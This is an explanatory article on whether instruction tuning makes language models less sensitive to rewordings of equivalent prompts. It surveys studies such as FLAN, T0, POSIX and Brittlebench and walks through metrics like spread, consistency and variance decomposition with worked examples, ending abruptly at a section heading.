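# Instruction tuning and how much language models' outputs vary across equivalent prompts

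## What are instruction tuning and prompt sensitivity?

Instruction tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns to carry out requests written in ordinary language. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning. Developers adopted instruction tuning partly because they hoped it would make models depend less on exact wording, but researchers still disagree about whether it does.

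Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a small example of prompt sensitivity in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. A model gets a multiple-choice question about which animal does not lay eggs, with the options chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles. When the prompt has the heading "Answers", the model correctly picks B, dogs. When the heading is "ANSWERS", it picks A, chickens. A person taking the same test would probably not notice the change in capitalization.

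Most users never find out about such flips, because they type one version of a question and see one answer. An automated system may likewise use only one version. For example, a search engine might use a language model to score how well each passage answers a query, with the same instruction for every passage. Choi (2026) points out in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* that changing that instruction can alter the scores and so reorder the results.

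### From predicting text to following instructions

Nearly every large language model starts with pretraining. Its developers gather an enormous quantity of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. A model with this training and no other is a base model, or pretrained model.

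This objective treats a request like any other text. A base model continues a prompt as if it were the opening of a document. Given the line "Translate 'good morning' into Spanish", it may supply the translation, or it may produce "Translate 'good night' into Spanish", since lines like that often come from lists of exercises. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, call base models text-completion models for this reason, and see a basic mismatch between next-token prediction and following instructions.

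*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) shows how large the mismatch can be. Its base model, LaMDA-PT, had 137 billion parameters. On a standard English-to-French test, the model scored 11.2 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) with no worked examples in the prompt and 31.5 with five. So the model could translate quite well, but the bare prompt mostly failed to bring the ability out. A better bare prompt might have narrowed the gap, since the prompts came from earlier work on GPT-3 and nobody had adjusted them for LaMDA-PT. After instruction tuning on kinds of task other than translation, the model averaged 32.9 with no examples.

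Instruction tuning is supervised training on pairs of prompts and responses. Each prompt $q_i$ contains an instruction and perhaps some input, such as a review to classify. Each response $r_i$ is the output the developers want. In the usual version, as Chatterjee and colleagues write it out, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\frac{\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{|r_i|} \log p\big(r_{i,j} \mid q_i, r_{i,1}, \dots, r_{i,j-1}\big)}{\sum_i |r_i|},$$

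where $|r_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. This is still next-token prediction, but the sum runs over response tokens only. The model reads the prompt and conditions on it, yet earns nothing for predicting it. (Some developers give the prompt tokens a weight too.) The data also differ from those of pretraining, because every example now has the form of a request followed by its fulfilment.

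Each pair contributes its own terms to the formula, and no term compares the model's responses to different wordings of the same instruction. If instruction tuning makes a model's responses more consistent across wordings, that is a side effect of fitting the pairs.

### FLAN and T0

Two projects established the method in the autumn of 2021. Wei and colleagues at Google named it "instruction tuning" and called their model FLAN, for Finetuned Language Net. They cite an earlier, similar experiment by Mishra and colleagues, who fine-tuned a much smaller model, with 140 million parameters, on instructions with examples.

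Wei and colleagues made the training data from 62 existing datasets, writing ten templates for each. A template is text with slots that can be filled from any item in the dataset to make a prompt. For each training item, they picked one of the dataset's templates at random. They then tested FLAN on types of task that it had not seen in tuning. For example, if the test was on entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), the tuning data contained no entailment datasets. They hoped the model had learned to follow instructions in general. FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in its prompt.

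The instructions accounted for part of this gain, beyond the effect of training on many tasks at once. Wei and colleagues also tuned a version on inputs and outputs without instructions, then gave it instructions at test time. Averaged over four held-out groups of tasks, it scored 37.3, compared with FLAN's 55.2. A version trained with only the task and dataset names before each input scored 46.6 under the same test instructions.

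The second project was T0, which Sanh, Webson and colleagues introduced in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 that had first been trained to fill gaps in text, then trained further on ordinary next-token prediction. They too computed the loss only on the response. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, at about a sixteenth of the size.

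The FLAN team wrote ten templates per dataset to "mitigate overfitting to any particular template". Sanh and colleagues addressed wording more explicitly, and one of their two research questions was whether training on a wider range of prompts makes a model more robust to how a prompt is phrased. They put out an open call for prompts, and 36 people at 24 institutions contributed. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task should be able to understand the prompt. Beyond that, they encouraged variety. For example, one prompt for detecting duplicate questions is written as if by an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether to merge two posts. The public collection grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets.

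### Which models a study compares

Studies of prompt sensitivity compare three kinds of model. A base model has only been pretrained. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow instructions across many tasks. A task fine-tuned model has had further supervised training on a single task, often with one fixed instruction. Choi's experiments are an example of the last kind. In the main set, on passage ranking, each training run used 10,000 pairs of search queries and passages with the same instruction, and the only responses were "Relevant" and "Irrelevant".

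Most models that companies release as "instruct" or "chat" versions have had preference training as well as instruction tuning. Preference training raises the probability of responses that people favour, or that a model of their preferences scores highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Both methods use a different training signal from instruction tuning and could affect prompt sensitivity differently.

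Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) warn about this in *POSIX*. When they compare a released chat model with its base model, they measure the combined effect of both stages. To separate the stages, they fine-tuned two base models themselves, on the FLAN data alone. Qin and colleagues compare base models with released instruct and chat models, and credit the difference to "supervised fine-tuning". Their comparison is still useful, but it does not show which stage caused the difference.

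"Supervised fine-tuning" is also an awkward term because it covers both instruction tuning and task fine-tuning. A "fine-tuned" model may not have started from a base model. All of Choi's models started from released instruction-tuned checkpoints, which the paper calls "pretrained". The study therefore compares the sensitivity of already tuned models with that of more specialised ones, which isn't evidence about what instruction tuning does to a base model.

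### When two prompts are equivalent

The whole subject rests on a judgement that two prompts ask for the same thing. In the *POSIX* study, Chatterjee and colleagues call prompts "intent-aligned" if they have the same underlying goal or meaning despite differences in wording, template or spelling. They made 20 variants of each of three kinds:

- Spelling errors. They picked one, two, four or eight tokens of the question and, in each, inserted a letter, dropped one, swapped two neighbours or replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard.
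- Template changes. They rearranged the layout around the question, using a scheme from earlier work by Sclar and colleagues. The switch from "Answers" to "ANSWERS" belongs here, as do changes of separator.
- Paraphrases. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo reword the question while keeping its meaning.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, divide changes more finely, into seven types, and treat replacing a word with a synonym separately from changing the word order. Studies also differ in which part of the prompt they reword. Chatterjee and colleagues paraphrase the question, while Choi keeps the query and passage fixed and paraphrases the instruction for what to do with them. This difference matters because a model's outputs could stay consistent under one kind of rewording but vary under the other.

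Prompts that seem equivalent can differ in ways that are easy to miss. Eight spelling errors may do little harm to a long question, but they would leave few words intact in the nine-word question about eggs. Paraphrases are riskier because rewording can add a condition unnoticed. In Choi's study, for example, one training instruction asks the model to decide whether a passage answers a query. A longer one describes the same decision but says to label the passage relevant only if it answers "directly and substantially". A passage that answers the query in passing might be relevant under the first instruction and irrelevant under the second, so a model that changed its label would be following its instructions. Choi therefore treats these as distinct training conditions. GPT-5.5 drafted the ten paraphrases used in testing, and Choi screened them and revised the wording by hand where necessary,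 so that each kept the same decision and the same two labels and added no requirement.

The early instruction-tuning datasets deliberately include many prompts that are not equivalent to the originals. Both FLAN and T0 included some that reversed a task, for instance by asking for a movie review instead of a verdict on one. Such prompts add variety to training, but Sanh and colleagues left them out when they scored T0.

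### Two opposed expectations

There is good reason to expect instruction tuning to make models more consistent across equivalent prompts. Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, observe that instruction datasets express the same expected behavior in many different wordings, and suggest that this should encourage consistency. One explanation is that if ten wordings all call for the same label, the wording carries no information about the label, so a model can ignore it without increasing its training loss. Qin and colleagues similarly suggest that their own results arise because tuned models have learned what a prompt template is for and can focus on the content. Sanh and colleagues directly test whether varied wording encourages consistency by changing the number of prompts per dataset.

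The same data could also leave a model sensitive to wording. Developers write a limited number of templates, and a model that learns to respond only to those can reach the same low training loss as one that also handles other wordings. FLAN's classification prompts, for example, ended with the word "OPTIONS" and a list of the possible answers. A model might learn from this to choose from whatever list it is given, but it might also come to rely on the list appearing in that form.

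Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) raise this second possibility in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*. They give an example in which a model answers correctly under an instruction from its tuning data but wrongly under an equivalent one that was not in that data, and suggest that such models may rely too much on the instructions they were trained on. That would be a serious defect, since instruction tuning is meant to let people describe new tasks in their own words.

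Both arguments could be right about different prompts. A tuned model might be steady across wordings close to those in its tuning data and less steady across others. Even if its outputs vary more on unfamiliar instructions, tuning may not have made things worse, because the base model might vary even more on the same prompts. Testing this requires running both models on the same set of equivalent prompts and choosing a measure of how much each model's outputs vary.

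## How is variability across equivalent prompts measured?

Researchers measure prompt sensitivity by asking a model the same questions under several equivalent prompts. They can then calculate how much the model's overall accuracy varies between prompts, or how often its answer to a single question changes. The same model can appear stable on one measure and sensitive on the other.

As an example, take four yes-or-no questions whose correct answer is always yes, and ask each one with three equivalent prompts (P1 to P3). Two imaginary models answer as follows:

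| Question | Steady, P1 | Steady, P2 | Steady, P3 | Shifting, P1 | Shifting, P2 | Shifting, P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

Both models get two questions right under every prompt. The steady model always gets the same two right, while the shifting model gets a different two right each time and doesn't answer any question the same way under every prompt.

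### Accuracy under each prompt

Let $a_l$ be a model's accuracy under prompt $l$. Its spread is

$$\max_l a_l - \min_l a_l.$$

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, defined spread as the difference in accuracy between a task's best and worst prompt templates. They sampled ten templates for each of 53 tasks and found a median spread of 7.5 points. The largest spread was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B.

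The measured spread depends on how many prompts a researcher tries, because an extra prompt can widen the range but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues therefore describe the spreads they measured over ten prompt layouts as lower bounds. These figures are not directly comparable with a spread measured over a hundred prompts.

Spread also includes noise. If a model guesses at random on 100 yes-or-no questions under each of ten prompts, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 15 points, even though no prompt is better than any other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise, which comes from drawing a new answer to the same question. Data noise comes from having only a sample of the possible questions. Using the same questions under every prompt reduces data noise but not prediction noise.

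The standard deviation of accuracy uses every prompt instead of the two extremes:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}(a_l-\bar a)^2},$$

where $k$ is the number of prompts and $\bar a$ is the mean accuracy. If a model scores 80% under nineteen prompts and 20% under one, its spread is 60 points but its standard deviation is only 13. Which number is more useful depends on how much the one bad prompt matters.

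Worst-prompt accuracy, $\min_l a_l$, may matter a lot to someone who cannot test prompts in advance, but it depends on the model's ability as well as its sensitivity to the prompt. A model that scores 40% under every prompt has a lower worst-prompt accuracy than one that scores between 50% and 90%, even though the first model's scores don't vary.

None of these measures distinguishes the two imaginary models, because both have a spread of zero, a standard deviation of zero and a worst-prompt accuracy of 50%. A model that fails every question under every prompt also has zero spread, so a low spread can simply mean that the model is bad at the task.

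Wording can also change which model ranks highest. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and kept the paraphrases that an annotator judged correct, roughly 200 per task. They ranked up to 16 instruction-tuned models under each paraphrase. On 15 of the 25 tasks, they found two paraphrases whose rankings disagreed more than they agreed. In one case, T0pp, a version of T0, fell from first place to ninth out of eleven.

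Those pairs disagree the most out of thousands, and each paraphrase was tested on 100 questions, so chance probably explains part of the disagreement. Across all paraphrases, the rankings agreed only weakly on ten simple word tasks but moderately or strongly on fifteen harder ones.

Some of the edits that made a difference were tiny. In one task, the model has to give a word without a certain letter. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the instruction lowered the average accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46, so neither word is clearly better.

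More recent models show similar reversals. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, modified well-known benchmarks, for example by adding typos, stray quotation marks or extra spaces. A single type of change altered the ranking of six open-weight Llama and Qwen models in 63% of cases.

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on who is asking. A developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product can search for a good one, and should care about the model's maximum accuracy across paraphrases. The developers of a general model should report the average. For a platform that needs both, they propose a combined score:

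$$\text{max} \times \big(1 - (\text{max} - \text{average})\big).$$

On a rhyming task, for example, Falcon-Instruct-7B had a maximum score of 0.74 across equivalent prompts but an average of only 0.17, which gives a combined score of about 0.32. The maximum alone would give a very misleading idea of how the model does with an ordinary prompt.

### Agreement between answers

Consistency measures whether a model gives the same answer to a question across prompts. The strict version is the share of questions that get identical answers under every template. Qin and colleagues use it to check their own measure, which is based on a model's internal workings. A more lenient version is the share of prompt pairs that give the same answer. The steady model scores 100% on both. The shifting model scores 0% on the strict version and 33% on the lenient one, since only one of the three pairs agrees on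 each question.

The strict version of the consistency measure counts a question as consistent only if every prompt produces the same answer, so it tends to fall as researchers add prompts. Neither the strict version nor the looser one requires knowing the correct answers, so a model that always picks option A counts as perfectly consistent. With free text, researchers also have to decide when two answers count as the same, because a simple string comparison would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement.

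The word "consistency" has a different meaning in Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, which is about classification. They use "sensitivity" for variation across rephrasings. Let $p(c \mid x)$ be the average probability, across rephrasings, that the model puts item $x$ in class $c$. If the model always gives a definite answer, this is just the share of rephrasings that lead to class $c$. With $C$ classes, the sensitivity of item $x$ is the normalised entropy

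$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x).$$

Sensitivity is 0 when every rephrasing leads to the same class, and 1 when the predictions are evenly divided among all the classes. On every question, the steady model has a sensitivity of 0 and the shifting model has a sensitivity of 0.92.

Their "consistency" compares two different items, $x$ and $x'$, that belong to the same class:

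$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\big|p(c \mid x) - p(c \mid x')\big|.$$

All four example questions belong to the class "yes". Averaged over all pairs of questions, including each question paired with itself, the steady model scores 0.5 because it always answers yes to two questions and no to the other two. The shifting model scores 0.83 because its mix of answers is similar on every question. It therefore counts as more consistent by this measure, even though its answers to each question vary.

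Errica and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the two quantities in their tests, after excluding cases where sensitivity was below 0.05. A reported improvement in consistency may therefore provide no evidence about paraphrases, depending on how the paper defines consistency.

They also show that sensitivity can reveal an ambiguity in the prompt. One of their datasets sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person or a number. The ten questions on which Llama 3 was most sensitive were all about dates, and the prompt did not specify which class dates belonged to. When the team added that dates count as numbers, sensitivity fell on all ten. The model then correctly classified a question about when the Hindenburg crashed under 29 of 30 rephrasings, up from 17.

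### POSIX: changes in probability

A model may give the same answer to two prompts but be much less sure of it under one of them. POSIX, the index that Chatterjee and colleagues introduced, is designed to register such changes. Take $N$ equivalent prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and let $y_j$ be the response that the model generates to $x_j$. The model's sensitivity on this set of prompts is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\frac{\big|\ln P(y_j \mid x_i) - \ln P(y_j \mid x_j)\big|}{L_j}.$$

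The numerator compares the log-probability of the response $y_j$ after another prompt, $x_i$, with its log-probability after $x_j$, the prompt that produced it. The difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and the absolute value makes rises and falls count equally. Dividing by $L_j$, the number of tokens in $y_j$, makes long and short responses comparable. The sum takes each pair of different prompts in both directions, which gives $N(N-1)$ terms to average. POSIX is the mean of $\psi$ over all the sets of prompts in a dataset.

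Suppose two prompts lead to the same one-token answer, with a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.6 under the other. The two terms, $|\ln(0.6/0.9)|$ and $|\ln(0.9/0.6)|$, both equal 0.405, so $\psi$ is 0.405. Since $e^{0.405} = 1.5$, this corresponds to a change in probability by a factor of 1.5. Consistency is perfect here, because the answer never changes. For prompts without worked examples, Chatterjee and colleagues report averages from about 0.07 to 1.67, which correspond to factors of roughly 1.07 and 5.3 per token.

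They wanted the index to reflect four things:

- the number of distinct responses;
- the entropy of their frequencies, which is higher when the model divides its responses evenly among several answers than when it gives one answer almost every time;
- how similar the responses are in meaning, with less similarity counting as more sensitivity;
- variation in the model's confidence in the same response.

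The formula directly includes only variation in confidence. The team argues that it captures the other three indirectly, because responses that differ a lot will usually have quite different probabilities under different prompts. To check this, they compared $\psi$ with each of the four on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. As expected, $\psi$ tended to rise with the number of responses, their entropy and the variation in confidence, and to fall as the responses became more similar in meaning.

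This is only a tendency, and it can fail for individual questions. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and "no" 0.49 under one prompt, and the reverse under another. Its answer flips, but $\psi$ is only 0.04, a tenth of its value in the earlier example, where the answer stayed the same. If the probability of "yes" instead falls from 0.99 to 0.01, $\psi$ is $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. Both flips count equally against consistency. Two studies using different measures could therefore disagree about which of two models is more sensitive, even if neither made a mistake.

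POSIX has drawbacks too. It requires the probability of a response after prompts that did not produce it, which many commercial services don't provide. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of prompts, so the 21 versions of each question in the study require 420 comparisons. Two responses that mean the same thing can raise the index if they use different words. Like consistency, POSIX does not depend on whether the answers are correct. It also has no upper limit, whereas PromptSensiScore, another index that Liu and Chu use, runs from 0 to 1.

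### Bad prompts and bad matches

A model's score on a question can change with the prompt for two reasons. Some prompts may be worse in general (a template effect), or a prompt may suit some questions and not others (an interaction between template and example). A developer could fix a template effect by choosing a better template, but this would not remove an interaction.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, separates the two by comparing ranges. Let $s_{jl}$ be the score on example $j$ under template $l$, between 0 and 1, and let $m$ be the number of examples. The local span takes the best and worst templates for each example separately, then averages the gaps:

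$$\text{span}_{\text{loc}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\Big(\max_l s_{jl} - \min_l s_{jl}\Big).$$

The global span is the ordinary spread, which averages over examples before picking the best and worst templates:

$$\text{span}_{\text{glob}} = \max_l \frac{1}{m}\sum_j s_{jl} - \min_l \frac{1}{m}\sum_j s_{jl}.$$

The global span is never larger than the local one. Sadrieh calls $1 - \text{span}_{\text{glob}}/\text{span}_{\text{loc}}$ the interaction fraction. It is zero if one template is best for every example and another is worst for every example. For the shifting model, the local span is 1 and the global span is 0, so the fraction is 100%.

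Across 11 test datasets and models trained from four base models, the fraction averaged 54%. This means that about half of the variation between the best and worst templates for an example disappears in whole-dataset averages, and no single template is best everywhere. The fraction was above 70% on ANLI (an entailment test) and WiC (a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences), but only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test on which a few templates did badly on nearly all the examples.

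The 54% is a ratio of ranges, not a share of variance in the statistical sense. A model that is close to guessing would also have a high fraction, because its answers would flip on individual examples while its accuracy stayed near chance. This may partly explain why the average was 66% for the smallest Qwen model and 41% for the largest. Consistent failure causes the opposite problem, since an example that a model always gets wrong shows no variation. Sadrieh therefore also reports the variance across templates for only the examples that the model gets right at least once.

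The local view also helps interpret a result from Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They made ten paraphrases of each request in a varied set of user requests, with GPT-4 drafting the paraphrases and people revising them. A GPT-4 model then estimated the probability that each response was better than a reference response. For Llama-2-70B-chat, this win rate averaged 29.18% over all the phrasings, 54.86% with the best phrasing of each request and 9.38% with the worst, a gap of 45.48 points between best and worst.

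The gap is a local span, although Sadrieh cites this work as an example of the global view, because Cao and colleagues picked the best and worst phrasings separately for each request and then averaged. The model did not score 9.38% under any one style of prompt. By the same method, the shifting model would have a worst score of 0% and a best score of 100%, even though its accuracy is 50% under every prompt. The gap also grows with the number of phrasings, from 16.33 points with two to 45.48 with all eleven, and any noise in the judge's scores would widen it further.

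Still, the result matters for users. It would be hard to warn them about bad phrasings in advance, because the worst phrasing for one model was rarely the worst for another. Even the three Llama models in the study all shared the same worst phrasing for only 2% of requests.

Romanou and colleagues work with variance instead of ranges. They score each answer $Y$ as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and split the total variance into

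$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}.$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance between questions in average accuracy, since some questions are harder than others. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the average variance within a question across prompts, including template effects and interactions. It is 0.222 out of a total variance of 0.25, or 89%, for the shifting model and zero for the steady model. Among real models, $V_{\text{prompt}}$ made up around half of the total variance for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are upper bounds on the effect of the prompt, because the team ran each prompt once and could not separate that effect from random variation in the model's answers.

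In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) uses a statistical model with separate terms for the prompt, the interaction between question and prompt, and repeated runs. On MMLU, all the terms involving the prompt made up 2.7% of the variance, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompts. By contrast, Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance on the same benchmark to the prompt.

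Much of the difference comes from what each study divides up. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of single answers, whereas Messing splits the variance of a mean score. Leaving out the terms for model, temperature and leftover error, the latter is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{nk} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{nkr},$$

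for $n$ questions, $k$ prompts and $r$ runs of each. The interaction term shrinks as the number of questions grows, because a flip from right to wrong on one question tends to cancel a flip from wrong to right on another. The prompts differed as well. Messing requires variants to keep the question text and answer format fixed, while the Brittlebench changes include typos and deleted words. On this evidence, a sensible rewording barely affects a model's average score on MMLU, but that is little comfort to a person with one question, for whom nothing cancels out.

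## Do instruction-tuned models vary less than their base models?

The answer depends largely on which part of the prompt changes. Instruction-tuned models usually vary less than their base models when researchers reword the instruction around a question, but the base models more often vary less when researchers reword the question itself or an open-ended request. Layout changes give mixed results. Most of these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024 and use open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

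### Rewording the instruction

Fierro and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B, a base model, with ten instruction-tuned versions of it that Wang and colleagues released in 2023, each trained on a different dataset. One dataset contains people's conversations with ChatGPT, for example, and another contains about 15,000 instructions that Databricks employees wrote. Wang and colleagues used the same training procedure and prompt format for all ten versions, so any differences between them should come from the data.

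Fierro and colleagues ran all eleven models on MMLU with three instructions and no worked examples. They also shuffled the answer options into three orders and averaged the results. The base model, LLaMA-7B, had a spread of 1.6 points, while every tuned version had a smaller spread, between 0.2 and 1.1 points.

However, there wasn't much variation to remove. The three instructions are very similar. One reads "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about" the subject, and another has the same meaning but uses two sentences. Sclar and colleagues, who tried ten layouts per task, found a median spread of 7.5 points. Chance probably contributed too. If a model guessed at random on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, separately for each of the three instructions, the expected gap between its best and worst scores would be about 0.6 points.

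Another problem is that LLaMA-7B barely beat random guessing on the test, getting 31.1% of the questions right when guessing would get 25%. A model that is mostly guessing can change many answers without changing its accuracy, so LLaMA-7B may have been more sensitive than its spread suggests. If so, tuning helped more than the drop in spread suggests, but it's hard to tell how much of that drop came from steadier answers and how much from better knowledge of the test. The version tuned on Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, had the lowest accuracy of the ten (33.6%) and the largest spread (1.1 points).

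Fierro and colleagues repeated the test on two other pairs of models. T5-XL scored 24.9% with a spread of 2.1 points, and its tuned version, Flan-T5-XL, scored 48.5% with a spread of 0.3. Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct both had a spread of 3.8 points, but neither did noticeably better than guessing, so their equal spreads are weak evidence of how tuning affects a model that can do the task.

*The language of prompting* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2023) tested a much wider range of wordings. The researchers wrote 550 prompts by hand, changing one grammatical feature or one word at a time, and used no worked examples. They compared OPT, a family of base models from Meta, with its instruction-tuned counterpart, OPT-IML, at 1.3 billion and 30 billion parameters. Two of their six datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, involve judging whether a film review is positive, and OPT-IML had been trained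 on both.

Small edits had large effects on the base model. With questions such as "Must you find this movie review positive?", OPT-30B averaged 82.9% on SST-2. With "might" in place of "must", it averaged 66.0%. OPT-IML-30B scored 92.6% and 92.9%. (Neither question is natural English, but most people could work out what to do with it.)

For each kind of change, the table below gives the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest average accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter models:

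| What changes | SST-2, OPT | SST-2, OPT-IML | IMDB, OPT | IMDB, OPT-IML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, statement or command | 3.7 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 18.6 |
| Tense | 7.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| Modal verb, such as "must" or "might" | 16.9 | 0.6 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Synonym for "review" | 16.4 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |

Tuning removed nearly all of the variation on SST-2 but not on IMDB, even though the task is the same. The largest gap was in OPT-IML-30B, which averaged 71.3% when the prompt was a statement, such as "You find this movie review positive", and 89.9% when it was a question. The smaller models showed the opposite pattern on IMDB, where the gap between questions, statements and commands fell from 15.7 points in OPT-1.3B to 1.0 in OPT-IML-1.3B. Leidinger and colleagues conclude that tuned models are more reliable on tasks they trained on, but that tuning does not fully solve the problem.

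On IMDB, even OPT-IML-30B's average accuracy with statements, 71.3%, was higher than OPT-30B's average with any of the three forms. Someone who cares about worst-prompt accuracy would prefer the tuned model here, even though its accuracy varies more.

A model can also be steady because the instruction has little effect on it. On IMDB, OPT-IML-1.3B scored 93.0% with no instruction, about the same as with one. It had trained on IMDB, so the review alone may have been enough to bring out the right kind of answer. This can't explain the steadiness on SST-2, where both OPT-IML models scored below chance without an instruction.

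Using words that were common in the tuning data did not reliably help either. Most of the film-review prompts in OPT-IML's tuning data contain the word "review", yet on IMDB, OPT-IML-30B scored lowest when the prompt used "review" (88.8%) and highest when it used "commentary" (93.1%).

Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, found a more uniform benefit from tuning. They compared four sizes of LLaMA, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, with Alpaca, a version of LLaMA instruction-tuned on machine-written examples. Alpaca had no preference training, so any difference comes from instruction tuning alone. They tested both families on ANLI, the entailment test, with worked examples in the prompt and the same 15 templates, taken from the public collection that grew out of the T0 project.

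To measure how often two templates led to the same answers, Weber and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance, given how often the model gives each answer. If two templates agree on 80% of questions and chance agreement is 50%, $\kappa$ is 0.6. The correction is useful because a model that nearly always says "yes" would otherwise look very consistent.

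Overall, agreement across the 15 templates was higher in the tuned models and rose with model size. However, Weber and colleagues still found two groups of templates that both gave high accuracy but produced very different answers, much like the shifting model in the earlier example.

Instruction-tuned models also differ in how much their performance varies with prompt wording. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) tested six wordings of a request to spot text that conflicts with its source. Most models scored about the same with every wording, but Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct's scores varied markedly. It did best with a version that left out "hallucination" and used "supports" instead of "contradicts".

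### Changing the layout

Chatterjee and colleagues used POSIX to compare base models with their released chat or instruct versions. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, reasoning problems from Big-Bench Hard (BBH) and open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset, such as "Describe the best way to store fresh berries." The prompts contained no worked examples. In each cell of the table below, the first number is for the base model and the second for the chat or instruct version. Lower numbers mean less sensitivity.

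| Models | MMLU, template changes | BBH, template changes | Alpaca, template changes | MMLU, paraphrases | Alpaca, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.12 → 0.81 | 0.73 → 0.99 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.25 → 0.66 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.16 → 0.86 | 0.85 → 0.97 | 0.18 → 0.13 | 0.09 → 0.10 | 0.23 → 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.11 → 1.05 | 0.58 → 0.75 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.25 → 0.41 |
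| Mistral-7B | 1.22 → 1.46 | 0.97 → 0.54 | 0.22 → 0.12 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.67 → 1.50 | 1.03 → 1.30 | 0.37 → 0.19 | 0.19 → 0.83 | 0.28 → 0.63 |

On MMLU, the chat version was less sensitive to template changes in every pair except Mistral. For Llama-2-7B, the typical change in a response's probability was a factor of about 3.1 per token in the base model and about 2.2 in the chat version. The chat versions were also less sensitive on Alpaca, except for Llama-3-8B, where the two versions tied.

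On BBH, the result for all five pairs was the reverse of that on MMLU. The base model was steadier in every pair except Mistral, where the instruct version was much steadier. The models, the measure and the kind of change were the same, so the task alone seems to have caused the reversal. One possible reason is that tuning data contain many multiple-choice questions formatted like MMLU's but fewer problems like BBH's, such as working out dates and evaluating logical expressions. This wouldn't explain why Mistral differed from the other four pairs on both datasets.

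In these results, tuning seems to help with template changes on MMLU but to hurt on BBH, so it is risky to generalise from MMLU, the most common test in this literature.

Sclar and colleagues compared Falcon-7B with Falcon-7B-Instruct on their 53 tasks, using prompts with either one or five worked examples. Instruction tuning did not eliminate the spread, which was at least 9 points on a fifth of the tasks for both models in both settings.

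Tuning did change which layouts worked well. When one layout scored higher than another with Falcon-7B, it also scored higher with Falcon-7B-Instruct only 61% of the time, and chance would give 50%. A layout chosen for a base model may therefore not be a good choice after tuning.

### What one worked example does

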